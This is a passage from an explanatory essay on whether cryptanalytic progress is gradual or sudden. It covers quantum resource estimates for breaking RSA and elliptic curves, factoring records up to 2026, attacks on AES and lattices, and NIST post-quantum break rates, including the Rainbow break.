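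Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten under the same assumptions. The lower 2026 estimates for RSA rest on different ones. Pappalardo and colleagues use roughly as many logical qubits and gates as Gidney, so nearly all of their fortyfold reduction comes from the hardware they assume and the error correction it permits. They assume cat qubits, superconducting circuits in which one of the two basic kinds of error, the bit flip, becomes exponentially rarer as the circuit holds more photons. Their estimate requires each qubit to go about a hundred years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If the interval is only an hour, the estimate rises to about 45,000 qubits.

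Other low estimates depend on demanding hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses arrays of movable atoms and estimates that breaking RSA would take 67,000 or 102,000 qubits, depending on how much of the computation runs in parallel. A design called Pinnacle needs fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits, but each one must connect to ten others. Babbush and colleagues think their own half-million-qubit machine, with four connections per qubit, is better understood and probably more feasible.

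For elliptic curves, the algorithm itself was still improving quickly in 2026. The best earlier design needed about 200 million Toffoli gates, while the design by Babbush and colleagues needed 70 to 90 million and about half as many logical qubits. They withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers and published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a claim is true without revealing why. The proof showed that they had a circuit that correctly added points on the curve for 9,000 random inputs. Adding points is the most computationally demanding part of the attack.

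Open circuits almost the same size as the secret ones soon appeared, in the June paper *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes a public contest, launched in late May, in which people and AI coding agents improve a shared circuit and a program checks every entry. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that entrants reduced the product of qubit and gate counts by 86%. Complete published attacks improved less, to about 39 million gates with 1,457 logical qubits. Gidney, one of the researchers who had withheld the circuits, wrote afterwards that announcing a secret solution is a good way to attract people to the problem.

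Guang and colleagues also split the attack into smaller runs, which a single uncorrected error is less likely to spoil. They proved that splitting alone can shrink the largest run by a factor of at most 1.86 if the total work is to stay reasonable. With more efficient arithmetic, they shrank it by a factor of 3.87, but this took 102 runs and almost nine times as much total work.

Shor's algorithm arrived suddenly, but the estimated resources needed to break RSA with it have fallen gradually. Pappalardo and colleagues find that the number of qubits multiplied by the number of days required fell by five orders of magnitude in fifteen years, taking algorithms, error correction and assumed hardware together. That is about 17 bits, or slightly more than one bit a year, similar to the rate at which SHA-1 lost collision resistance after 2005.

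### The machines of late 2026

*Quantum Horizon* (2026) lists the largest machines in mid-2026 as IBM's Condor, with 1,121 physical qubits, and Atom Computing's array of 1,180 atoms. Newer machines are often smaller but more accurate. According to Heffernan, Quantinuum's Helios has 98 qubits and IBM's Nighthawk r2 has 120, and both companies plan error-corrected machines for 2029.

Going from Condor's size to half a million qubits would take about nine doublings. The qubits also have to get better. Helios has run 48 logical qubits, but with only about two physical qubits for each, whereas Gidney's design uses between 430 and 1,352. His attack can tolerate an error in each logical qubit about once every 10¹⁵ rounds of error correction. *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (Ivezic, 2026) adds that Gidney's design assumes a perfect grid, although real chips contain some defective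 qubits.

Small demonstrations are a poor guide to progress. In 2026 the company Project Eleven announced that an entrant in its competition had broken a 15-bit elliptic-curve key on a public quantum computer. Gidney objected that the organisers had not checked that the method failed when it should. A 15-bit key has only 32,768 possible values, so an ordinary computer testing random guesses will soon find the right one, even if the quantum computer outputs only noise.

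Pappalardo and colleagues propose a better milestone, a discrete logarithm modulo a 512-bit prime with an 80-bit exponent. Ordinary computers can already solve this problem, but a quantum computer would need every component of the full RSA attack to solve it. They estimate it would take 6,656 cat qubits and 21 minutes. Breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take only 3.4 times as many qubits, although each one must go a hundred years between bit flips instead of two months. The last clear warning might therefore come shortly before RSA is broken.

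### How sudden the crossing could be

Babbush and colleagues expect the arrival of such a machine to be a "singular discontinuity in the history of digital security". Whether that is right depends on the measure. The number of qubits an attack needs has fallen fairly steadily, and anyone can follow it. But the size of the largest key a quantum computer has really broken has stayed close to zero, and could reach 2,048 bits within a few years.

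Longer keys would not delay the break for long. Gidney estimates that breaking a 4,096-bit RSA key would take about 2,700 logical qubits and 40 billion gates, so doubling the key length from 2,048 bits roughly doubles the size of the machine and multiplies the work by six. The same doubling makes the number field sieve about 2⁴⁰ times slower.

The speed of an attack also depends on the kind of quantum computer. On superconducting hardware, an attacker could compute in advance the half of the elliptic-curve attack that depends only on the curve. Once a victim's public key appeared, the rest would take about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief could sometimes redirect a payment while it was waiting. Trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines are a hundred to a thousand times slower per operation. If one of those machines came first, the attacker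 would have to target keys that had been public for a long time, and others would have some time to react. But the owner of the first machine might not announce it, and users would learn of the break only from its effects.

### Recorded traffic and deadlines

An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a suitable quantum computer exists, which Townsend (2026), in *Quantum and Cybersecurity*, calls "harvest now, decrypt later". A message sent in 2026 that has to stay secret for twenty years is at risk if such a machine arrives before 2046. Protecting signatures is less urgent, because a forger needs the machine while people still trust the old key.

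US deadlines reflect this difference. Heffernan reports that the most important federal systems must replace their key-agreement methods by the end of 2030 and their signatures by the end of 2031. NIST plans to deprecate RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* gives an earlier date, 1 January 2027, for new equipment in national security systems. Gidney does not expect a large enough machine by 2030 but supports NIST's dates because "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

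Most browser traffic to Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, but Heffernan reports that only about 15% of the website servers behind Cloudflare do, so the connection between Cloudflare and the website often still relies on the old methods. The replacements also need more scrutiny, especially now that there is a theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices. Pappalardo and colleagues argue that researchers should work as hard on quantum attacks against the new schemes as they have on Shor's algorithm.

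### Is this a stored jump?

Shor's algorithm is the reverse of a hardware overhang because the software is ready but no adequate machine exists yet. One can reasonably call it a stored jump, since breaking RSA requires no further mathematical discovery and the first adequate machine would deliver the whole gain at once. Software improvements made in the meantime add to that gain and reduce the size of the machine needed.

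Most of the 68-bit gain comes from Shor's original idea, although the attack people will eventually run is not the one he published. A 1996 design needed about 14,300 logical qubits and 690 billion Toffoli gates to break 2,048-bit RSA. Gidney and Ekerå calculate that, even with modern error correction, it would take 4.1 billion qubit-days, about 700 times as many as their own design. A factor of 700 accounts for only nine or ten bits. Quantum error correction, which researchers invented in 1995 and 1996, is a stronger reason not to credit Shor's idea alone, because the algorithm could not run at this scale without it.

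A more serious objection to using the case as evidence about software is that a better algorithm usually matters because people can run it on machines they already own, and Shor's algorithm offered no speedup on those machines. The case shows that one idea can remove most of the work from a famous problem, but also that putting the idea to use can take decades of slow and expensive engineering, which outsiders can partly observe.

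The wait also gives defenders time to reduce the damage. If every user switches to quantum-resistant cryptography before the machine arrives, the algorithm will break only recorded old traffic and keys that nobody relies on. Some users can't switch, though. Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoins in an early type of address that exposes the public key, and estimate that up to 2.3 million vulnerable coins are dormant. Many of the owners have probably lost their private keys, so they can't move the coins to safer addresses.

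## Problems where progress stayed gradual

While engineers worked towards a quantum computer that could run Shor's algorithm, other researchers kept attacking RSA with ordinary computers. Their results form the longest record of progress in cryptanalysis. This record and similar ones for AES, lattices and elliptic curves provide a baseline for comparison with the sudden breaks.

### Fifty-six years of factoring records

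Nadia Heninger, who helped set the 2019 and 2020 records, explains in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that researchers need regular records to update their advice on key sizes. The table lists some of the largest numbers factored with general methods.

| Date | Digits | Bits | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 39 | 129 | Continued fractions |
| 1984 | 71 | 233 | Quadratic sieve |
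| April 1994 | 129 | 426 | Quadratic sieve |
| April 1996 | 130 | 430 | Number field sieve |
| August 1999 | 155 | 512 | Number field sieve |
| May 2005 | 200 | 663 | Number field sieve |
| December 2009 | 232 | 768 | Number field sieve |
| February 2020 | 250 | 829 | Number field sieve |
| 3 September 2026 | 260 | 862 | Number field sieve |
| 19 September 2026 | 270 | 896 | Number field sieve |

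The record grew at a nearly steady rate, by 4.0 digits a year from 1970 to 1999 and by 4.3 a year from 1999 to 2026. The table leaves out numbers with a special form that makes them easier to factor, such as the 307-digit number in Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (2007).

Even so, forecasts both underestimated and overestimated progress. In 1977 Rivest estimated that factoring a certain 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years, and volunteers did it in 1994. After the 768-bit record, the team extrapolated the trend in its announcement, reproduced in ScienceBlog's *New record in the area of prime number decomposition*, and predicted that 1,024-bit keys would be about as vulnerable within a decade. Nearly seventeen years later, the public record is 896 bits.

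### How the sieves work

Both sieves look for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N. To factor 1,649, the attacker squares numbers just above its square root and subtracts 1,649:

41² − 1,649 = 32 = 2⁵

43² − 1,649 = 200 = 2³ × 5²

Neither result is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1,649. Since 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, the difference 114² − 80² = 34 × 194 must be a multiple of 1,649. The greatest common divisor of 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

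For a large N, the attacker collects millions of results that have only small prime factors, then uses linear algebra to find some whose product is a square. Carl Pomerance's quadratic sieve of 1981 finds these results quickly. If 5 divides x² − N for one value of x, it also does so for x + 5, x + 10 and so on, so a program can mark every fifth value without dividing. Its running time has α = 1/2 in L-notation.

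The quadratic sieve tests numbers with about half as many digits as N, and numbers that long rarely have only small factors. The number field sieve, which grew out of an idea John Pollard had in 1988, works with smaller numbers. The attacker writes N in some base m and uses its digits as the coefficients of a polynomial. In base 11, for example, 1,649 becomes f(x) = x³ + 2x² + 6x + 10, with f(11) = 1,649. Arithmetic with a root of f mirrors arithmetic with m modulo N. For each pair of small whole numbers a and b, the attacker computes a − bm and b³f(a/b), and keeps the pair if both results have only small factors. Two numbers must pass the test instead of one, but for large N they are so much smaller than the quadratic sieve's that α falls to 1/3.

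The record hardly shows this change, so a steady record doesn't prove that the underlying ideas arrived steadily. Pomerance later wrote that the number field sieve factored the 130-digit number in about 15% of the time the quadratic sieve would have taken, a gain of less than three bits. But for a 2,048-bit key, the two formulas give about 2¹⁴⁶ steps for the quadratic sieve and 2¹¹⁷ for the number field sieve, a gain of roughly 30 bits. The new method overtook the old one at about the size people could then factor, so the record stayed smooth while much longer keys lost a lot of security at once.

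### Separating hardware from algorithms

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) examined factoring alongside logic problems, board games, physics simulation, optimisation and machine learning. Grace estimated that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. The improvements were mostly incremental, and progress was fairly smooth on a scale of years. For factoring, Grace found that the record had grown by about 5.5 digits a year over the previous two decades.

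Two factorisation records from the 1990s give a rough check. The 129-digit number took about 5,000 MIPS years and the 155-digit one about 8,000, or 1.6 times as much work. Under the formula for the quadratic sieve, the longer number should have taken about 110 times as much. Better methods therefore cut the work by a factor of about 70, or six bits, in five years. Hardware that doubles in power every two years gains two and a half bits in that time.

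Later gains came mostly from better software for the same algorithm. When Boudot and colleagues computed discrete logarithms modulo a 795-bit prime in 2019, they compared their program with the one used for the 768-bit record of 2016. On identical machines, the 795-bit computation took about a quarter less time, although it was 2.25 times harder according to the running-time formula. The software had therefore become about three times faster, a gain of 1.6 bits in about three years, which is close to the pace of hardware improvement.

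### The records and rumours of 2026

*50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 260-digit number RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 270-digit RSA-896. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude and idle graphics processors. In November Lu factored RSA-270, which also has 270 digits but is one bit shorter than RSA-896.

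*Is RSA broken?* (2026), an online tracker, describes these results as faster engineering with no new mathematics, and its figures support that. RSA-250 took about 2,700 core-years in 2020, so the formula predicts about 7,000 for RSA-260. Lu needed 13.5 years of graphics-processor time, so each graphics processor did the work of roughly 500 of the older cores. Scaling up from Lu's result, the formula predicts 35 graphics-processor years for RSA-896. Weis needed about 30, a smaller gap than a better algorithm would have produced.

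The two records don't count as a jump on AI Impacts' measure either. From 1999 to 2020 the record grew by about 15 bits a year, and at that rate it would have reached roughly 930 bits by September 2026. AI reduced the number of people needed to set a record. By the tracker's estimate, a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, and a 2,048-bit key about 35 billion times as much.

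In November, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, reduced the work needed to factor 1,024-bit RSA keys and to forge signatures made with them. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

On 25 November Google Research published six mathematics papers written by AI agents. One proves the number field sieve's running time without unproven assumptions. Until then, number theorists had assumed that the numbers the sieve tests are products of small primes about as often as random numbers of the same size, and the best fully proved bound for factoring had α = 1/2. The proof does not make the sieve faster. Key lengths were already based on the estimate it confirms, as Charles Guillemet of the hardware-wallet company Ledger pointed out in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI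 Has Cracked RSA* (2026).

The papers appeared on the day Scott Aaronson repeated a rumour that OpenAI or Anthropic could factor in polynomial time, and some people took them to be the rumoured break. As of 28 November, no laboratory had published such an algorithm, according to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026). By then Aaronson had clarified that the breakthrough he had specific information about posed no imminent danger to any deployed system.

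### AES

AES has lost about two bits of security since it became a standard in 2001. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published the biclique attack, the first to beat exhaustive key search on the full cipher without relying on related keys. It takes 2^126.1 steps for 128-bit keys, 2^189.7 for 192-bit keys and 2^254.4 for 256-bit keys. The attack still considers every key, but it saves work by grouping keys that share part of the computation. For 128-bit keys, it also needs the victim to decrypt up to 2^88 blocks of the attacker's choosing. Biaoshuai Tao and Hongjun Wu improved the attack by roughly another tenth of a bit in 2015.

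In 2000, attacks that avoid trying every key reached seven of the ten rounds in AES-128. Later work, including the AI-designed attack of 2026, has made the seven-round attack faster but has not reached an eighth round.

Progress against AES looks much less gradual if the attacker can make the victim use several keys that differ in chosen ways. In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich found an attack of this kind on AES-256 that takes about 2^99.5 steps, a loss of more than 150 bits of security. Properly designed systems pick keys independently, so the attack had almost no practical effect.

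### Lattices

The standard attack on learning with errors extends LLL, which improves two neighbouring vectors at a time. The attack instead finds a shortest vector in a block of β dimensions and repeats this across the basis. The best known way to handle a large block is another kind of sieve, which combines pairs of long vectors into shorter ones and takes about 2^(cβ) steps on an ordinary computer. A series of papers lowered c from 0.415 in 2008 to 0.292 in 2016, which reduced the exponent for a block of 400 dimensions from 166 to 117. This large loss of security came in several steps, mostly before the designers of ML-KEM chose their key sizes. The constant was still 0.292 when NIST published the standard in 2024.

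Practical records moved less evenly. In 2019 Martin Albrecht and colleagues released a sieving program that solved a 151-dimensional challenge 400 times faster than the reported time for the previous record, which was in 150 dimensions. This gain of almost nine bits had little effect on estimates of ML-KEM's security, because the scheme's designers had already assumed that attackers could sieve efficiently.

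Those estimates are uncertain anyway. The designers thought breaking the smallest version would take about 2¹⁵¹ operations, but allowed for anything from 2¹³⁵ to 2¹⁶⁵. In 2022 MATZOV, a unit of the Israeli military, described an attack that would bring the figure slightly below NIST's target of 2¹⁴³. The next year Léo Ducas and Ludo Pulles showed that a key assumption behind this type of attack contradicts established results. The disputed difference is about ten bits, well within the designers' original range.

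### Elliptic curves, until December 2026

Attacks on elliptic curves over prime fields improved the least of all. The best general attack was still Pollard's method of 1978, which takes about √n steps on a group of n points. Treating each point and its negative as one reduces the work by a factor of √2, and for well-chosen curves that was almost the only reduction published in four decades. The largest curves broken in public had 79 bits in 1997, 109 in 2002 and 112 in 2009. Each extra bit of key length multiplies the work by only √2, so the 112-bit break took less than three times as much computation as the 109-bit one.

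On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had reported discoveries that weaken some systems in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that both had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies didn't name any algorithm and are withholding their methods. They said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public.

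The evidence points to 256-bit elliptic curves. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the NSA told organisations to look for elliptic curves other than the longer P-384 and P-521, but did not flag RSA. He infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the agency mentioned no progress on quantum ones. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) says that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will no longer trust certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. But Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

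Nobody has published the size of the loss. In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, Cook (2026) reports speculation that an N-bit curve now offers N/3 bits of security instead of N/2. A 256-bit key would then fall from 128 bits to 85, which Cook guesses would put the price of an attack between $10 million and $1 billion. If the speculation is right, the loss of 43 bits equals 86 years of hardware progress. At the old rate of half a bit in about forty years, it would have taken roughly 3,400 years, mostly because earlier progress was so slow.

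### Why some problems held out longer

A problem's age is only a weak guide to whether progress on it will stay gradual. Merkle–Hellman lasted four years and SIKE eleven, while RSA has lasted almost fifty. But elliptic-curve cryptography was 41 years old in 2026, and the running time of the best algorithm for discrete logarithms in small-characteristic fields had kept the same growth rate for nearly thirty years when Joux lowered it.

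Scrutiny probably matters more than age, since far more people have studied AES and factoring than ever studied isogenies. Elliptic curves were also heavily studied. Anyone who could break Bitcoin's curve with a practical amount of computation could steal a fortune, but no mathematical break became known in more than a decade.

Mathematical structure better explains why progress stayed gradual. AES has no trapdoor, and its designers included more rounds than known attacks required. RSA has a lot of structure, but cryptanalysts found ways to exploit it early, and its keys are now long enough to allow for those attacks. Elliptic-curve keys could be short because nobody had found any structure to exploit on ordinary curves. If someone does, such a scheme could lose more security than RSA, because its key lengths don't allow for that kind of attack.

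Luck and secrecy may each explain some of the difference. In 2015 the National Security Agency dropped P-256 from its list of approved algorithms and kept P-384. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the agency already knew of a weakness. There is no direct evidence for this, but if it is true, a sudden advance stayed out of the public record for at least eleven years.

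A long record of steady progress is good evidence of what known methods will do next year with better machines and more careful programming, but much weaker evidence of whether someone will find a different method. In November 2026, the record for elliptic curves gave no sign that anyone was about to find one.

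## What is counted and what is missed

SIKE and MD5 are famous because people broke them, and AES is famous partly because nobody has. Cases chosen for their fame can show how a sudden break happens, but not how often. Estimating the frequency requires a list of designs drawn up before anyone knew which would fail. Competitions run by standards agencies produce such lists.

### The 69 entries in NIST's competition

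In 2016 NIST invited cryptographers to submit encryption and signature schemes that could withstand quantum computers. It posted 69 complete submissions in December 2017, asked the public to attack them, and in January 2019 chose some for a second round. Breaking any entry had to take at least as much work as finding a 128-bit AES key, which NIST estimates would take 2¹⁴³ logic-gate operations on an ordinary computer.

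In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) checked what had become of all 69 entries. He counts an entry as broken if a published attack on its smallest version clearly takes less work than the AES search. He used a well-known pool and actual selections so that he couldn't pick a sample to suit a conclusion. However, he helped design several of the entries and often criticises NIST, so he is not a neutral observer.

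| Group | Known to be broken by December 2023 |
|---|---|
| All 69 entries | about 48% |
| Entries that nobody broke in the first round | about a quarter |
| Entries that NIST selected for the second round | about 36% |

Surprisingly, NIST's selections did worse than the first-round survivors as a whole. NIST may have favoured fast schemes with small keys, which tend to have smaller safety margins. Or cryptanalysts may have concentrated on the schemes that could become standards and ignored the rest, in which case the rejected entries only look safer.

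These rates could be too low, because Bernstein counts every unclear case as safe. The smallest version of Kyber, the entry that became ML-KEM, counts as unbroken even though its designers' range of estimates extends below 2¹⁴³. He also leaves out programming errors. He wrote on the cr.yp.to blog in June 2026 that attacks exploiting such bugs aren't cryptanalysis, but that users still need secure software. On the other hand, an entry stays on the broken list even if its designers later repaired it or its larger versions are still safe.

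In the table, an attack that takes 2¹⁴⁰ operations counts the same as one that takes an hour. The table therefore shows how often new designs miss their security target, which happens much more often than practical breaks.

Published attacks don't stop working, so 48% is still a lower limit in late 2026. By 2025 NIST had chosen five of the 69 entries for standards: Kyber, Dilithium (now ML-DSA), Falcon (FN-DSA), SPHINCS+ and HQC. No published attack has clearly brought any of the five below the AES target. Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices doesn't change this, because it is galactic, meaning that it beats other methods only on problems too large to matter in practice. Bernstein is less comfortable relying on Kyber. He pointed out on the cr.yp.to blog (2025) that general attacks on lattices keep improving and that many post-quantum proposals have failed.

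A second group is now going through the same process. NIST accepted 40 additional signature schemes in 2023, kept 14 in 2024 and nine in May 2026. HAWK, which Anthropic's AI model weakened, comes from this group. NIST drops some schemes for being slow or for resembling a better one, so the shrinking numbers are not a failure rate.

### Rainbow

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of three signature finalists in NIST's third round when Ward Beullens of IBM Research broke its smallest version in February 2022.

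A Rainbow public key is a list of quadratic polynomials. The version that Beullens, in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, attacked has 64 polynomials in 96 variables, with all arithmetic in a field of 16 elements. Signing a document means finding values of the variables that produce 64 prescribed outputs. The signer can do this because of a secret 32-dimensional space of inputs on which every polynomial is zero. To find a vector in that space, the attacker picks a random input x and computes

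D(y) = P(x + y) − P(x) − P(y)

where P stands for the whole list of polynomials. The squared terms cancel, so D is linear in y. Rainbow's design forces D to send the secret space into another 32-dimensional space, so on the secret space it behaves like a random 32 × 32 matrix. About one such matrix in 15 sends some nonzero vector to zero. If the attacker has picked a lucky x, there is therefore a secret vector o with D(o) = 0. That condition supplies 64 linear equations, which reduce the 96 unknowns to 32, and the quadratic equations P(o) = 0 are then enough to find o. One secret vector removes the outer layer of the key, and an older attack quickly recovers the rest.

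Each guess took 3 hours and 32 minutes on a laptop, so a full attack takes 53 hours on average. The next table gives the base-2 logarithm of the number of gates each attack needs.

| Version | Best earlier attack | Beullens's attack | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second round, level 1 | 123 | 61 | 62 |
| Second round, level 3 | 151 | 131 | 20 |
| Second round, level 5 | 191 | 164 | 27 |
| Third round, level 1 | 127 | 69 | 58 |
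| Third round, level 3 | 177 | 157 | 20 |
| Third round, level 5 | 226 | 206 | 20 |

The 53-hour figure is for the second-round version of Rainbow. Its designers had already replaced that version with a slightly larger one, which would take about 2⁸ times as long to break, or a year and a half on one laptop. If computing power doubles every two years, the loss of 58 bits equals 116 years of hardware progress. The larger versions lost much less and remained infeasible to break, so a count that includes only the smallest version of each scheme, as Bernstein's does, will tend to record the most dramatic result.

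The European project NESSIE had recommended a related signature scheme, SFLASH, in 2003, but four years later cryptanalysts could forge its signatures in about a second.

### Algorithms outside cryptography

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, a broader 2021 survey by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, covered 113 families of algorithms, mostly from textbooks. It traced how the best known growth rate for each problem had changed since the 1940s. About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in completely new ways. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

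Large gains are therefore fairly common in general computing too, but they took decades to reach 14% of the families, whereas nearly half of NIST's entries failed in six years. The comparison is unfair because textbook problems such as sorting already had many good solutions, while most of NIST's entries were new and faced people trying to break them. The survey also tracks growth rates, so it leaves out most of the engineering that has made factoring programs faster, and it would count a galactic algorithm as a full improvement.

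### Unrecorded failures

Suppose thirty teams each spend a year attacking a different cryptosystem and one team succeeds. The break is published, but the 29 failed attempts usually aren't, so someone who reads only published papers will overestimate how likely an attack is to work. The talk "How to not break SIDH" was a rare public account of failed attacks.

This bias doesn't affect the NIST figures, because they count every entry, whether or not anyone published an attack on it. But the list doesn't show how much work went into attacking each entry, so one that nobody tried to break looks the same as one that resisted a thousand hours of work.

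Bernstein discusses a model in which every cryptosystem is breakable and the chance of finding the attack rises with the time people spend searching. The model is consistent with any break and with any failure to find one, since the search may not have gone on long enough. Bernstein objects that it is hard to see how the model could make a testable prediction. Records of effort would help a little, because they would distinguish a scheme that survived a long search from one that nobody had examined. CIRG has asked AI companies to report their failed attacks, which would produce such records.

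Timing also biases the count. An agency that avoids schemes with known breaks will have a perfect record on the day it announces its choices. NIST's July 2022 list had no known breaks for a few weeks, until the attack on SIKE. The true failure rate becomes clear only gradually, as later breaks are found, which is why Bernstein studied the choices of 2019 instead of more recent ones.

### Keys just beyond reach

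Short keys make a scheme faster and more attractive, so designers often choose the shortest ones that meet their security target. Kyber's designers estimated that its smallest version was only eight bits above NIST's target. If that estimate were exact, an attack 512 times faster would put Kyber on the broken list, although the attack would still need 2¹⁴² gates, far more than anyone can run. The same speedup against a scheme with a 100-bit margin would attract little attention.

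Thin margins can produce a series of breaks without any sudden progress. If attacks on a family of schemes improve by one bit a year, every scheme with an eight-bit margin falls below its security target within about eight years. A list of those failures would look alarming even though the work needed for an attack had fallen only gradually.

This effect increases the number of breaks but not the number of bits of security that any one attack removes. It can't explain the breaks of SIKE or the smallest version of Rainbow, because no plausible choice of margin turns a small improvement into a loss of 58 bits.

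### New schemes

Cryptanalysts broke 20 of the 69 entries in the first thirteen months, or 29%. Bernstein cites an earlier study of 15 entries in the AES competition that put the chance of a public break within a year at about a third. After the first round the pace dropped to roughly 6% a year, with a quarter of the survivors broken over the next five years.

Cryptanalysts break the weakest designs first, so the ones that remain are stronger on average. A break rate estimated from famous breaks is therefore too high for systems that have survived decades of study. For example, the rate for young schemes such as Merkle–Hellman and SIKE is weak evidence of how likely AES is to be broken.

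However, a scheme's age does not guarantee its security, as Joux's work on discrete logarithms and the weakness reported in December 2026 show. Such cases are rarer than breaks of new schemes, but they affect many more users.

One could try to do better by judging a new scheme on the record of similar schemes. For example, Bernstein points to the poor record of encryption schemes whose designers presented non-commutative operations (in which the order matters) as an advantage. Such a rule can usefully keep people away from weak designs, but it does harm if it keeps them away from strong ones. Bernstein suggests testing such rules by applying them to old entries and checking which ones later failed.

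### Forgotten warnings

Researchers had found attacks on Rainbow long before headlines described it as falling in a weekend. They published several against Rainbow and its predecessors in the early 2000s, but little changed after 2008 until NIST's competition revived interest. During the second round, Ray Perlner and Daniel Smith-Tone showed that one of the old attacks worked better than people had thought, and the designers enlarged the keys slightly. In 2020 Beullens reduced the security of the smallest version by 20 bits. Rainbow's designers replied that it still met NIST's requirements.

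These warnings greatly affect the size of the discontinuity on AI Impacts' measure. If the 20 bits represent fifteen years of progress since Rainbow's publication in 2005, the further loss of 58 bits in 2022 is a discontinuity of about 42 years. If the trend starts in December 2017, when cryptanalysts began studying the scheme again, the earlier rate is about seven bits a year and the discontinuity is only about seven years, which AI Impacts wouldn't count because its threshold is ten years.

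People look for warnings after a break and usually find some, but unbroken schemes have partial attacks too. Cryptanalysts have been able to attack seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 since 2000, and if the full cipher were broken tomorrow, those attacks would look like warnings. To find out how well partial attacks predict full breaks, one would also have to count the partial attacks that were not followed by one.

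### Secret knowledge

In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers. The later attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 used the same principle. The method broke FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, with a few thousand chosen messages. DES was more than ten years older but resisted the method surprisingly well. Attacking it this way required 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, which was less practical than trying all 2⁵⁶ keys.

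In 1994, Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, disclosed that IBM's team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed the cipher to resist it. After discussions with the National Security Agency, IBM kept quiet because explaining the design would have revealed the method. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, described what is essentially RSA in 1973, four years before the public heard of it, and the agency kept this secret until 1997.

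An intelligence agency may already know of a break that appears as a jump in the published record. That doesn't mean the secret progress was gradual. IBM's team may have found differential cryptanalysis just as suddenly in the 1970s as the public did in 1990. Secrecy makes the public dates too late and hides some breaks completely, so the public count is too low. Secret work isn't always ahead, though, since the makers of Flame used a less efficient method than a published one.

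Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the attacks they confirmed on 5 December 2026, so nobody outside a small group can yet say how large those jumps were or when they happened.

### Claims that did not hold up

Some reported breaks are wrong. On 10 April 2024, *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of learning with errors. By Regev's earlier proof, the algorithm would also estimate the length of the shortest vector in any n-dimensional lattice to within a factor of about n^4.5. Nobody had even a subexponential quantum algorithm for that problem.

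Each run of the algorithm's nine-step quantum part is supposed to produce one exact linear equation in the secret numbers and the errors. After about n runs, where n is the number of secret numbers, ordinary algebra would recover the secret. Chen said from the start that the method couldn't break Kyber. With errors as small as Kyber's, it needs a modulus of at least about n², which is 262,144 when n is 512, and Kyber's modulus is only 3,329.

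Eight days later Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a mistake in the ninth step, which extracts the equation. Chen couldn't repair it and withdrew the main claim. The first step is still of interest because it produces a quantum state much like those in the extrapolated dihedral coset problem, for which Bai, Jangir and colleagues published a quasi-polynomial algorithm the following year.

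A correct theorem can also sound more threatening than it is. *Module Lattice Security (Part II)* (Luo, 2026) extends CDPR, a 2016 quantum attack on rank-1 lattices, to the module lattices behind ML-KEM. The method splits a module lattice into rank-1 pieces, attacks each separately and keeps the shortest vector it finds. Luo claims that, under a condition on the basis, this vector is at most about e^√n times as long as the lattice's typical spacing, compared with about eⁿ for general polynomial-time methods.

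For ML-KEM, n is 256, so e^√n is e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million, ignoring the smaller factors in the bound. Anyone can write down vectors of length 3,329 in ML-KEM's lattice by putting the modulus in one position and zeros elsewhere, and these reveal nothing about the key. A guarantee in the millions therefore does not threaten ML-KEM. Luo's paper doesn't seem to have changed cryptographers' view of the scheme. Seven months after it appeared, Ryan wrote that the most practical attacks on lattice schemes essentially ignore the algebraic structure.

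### The rumours of November 2026

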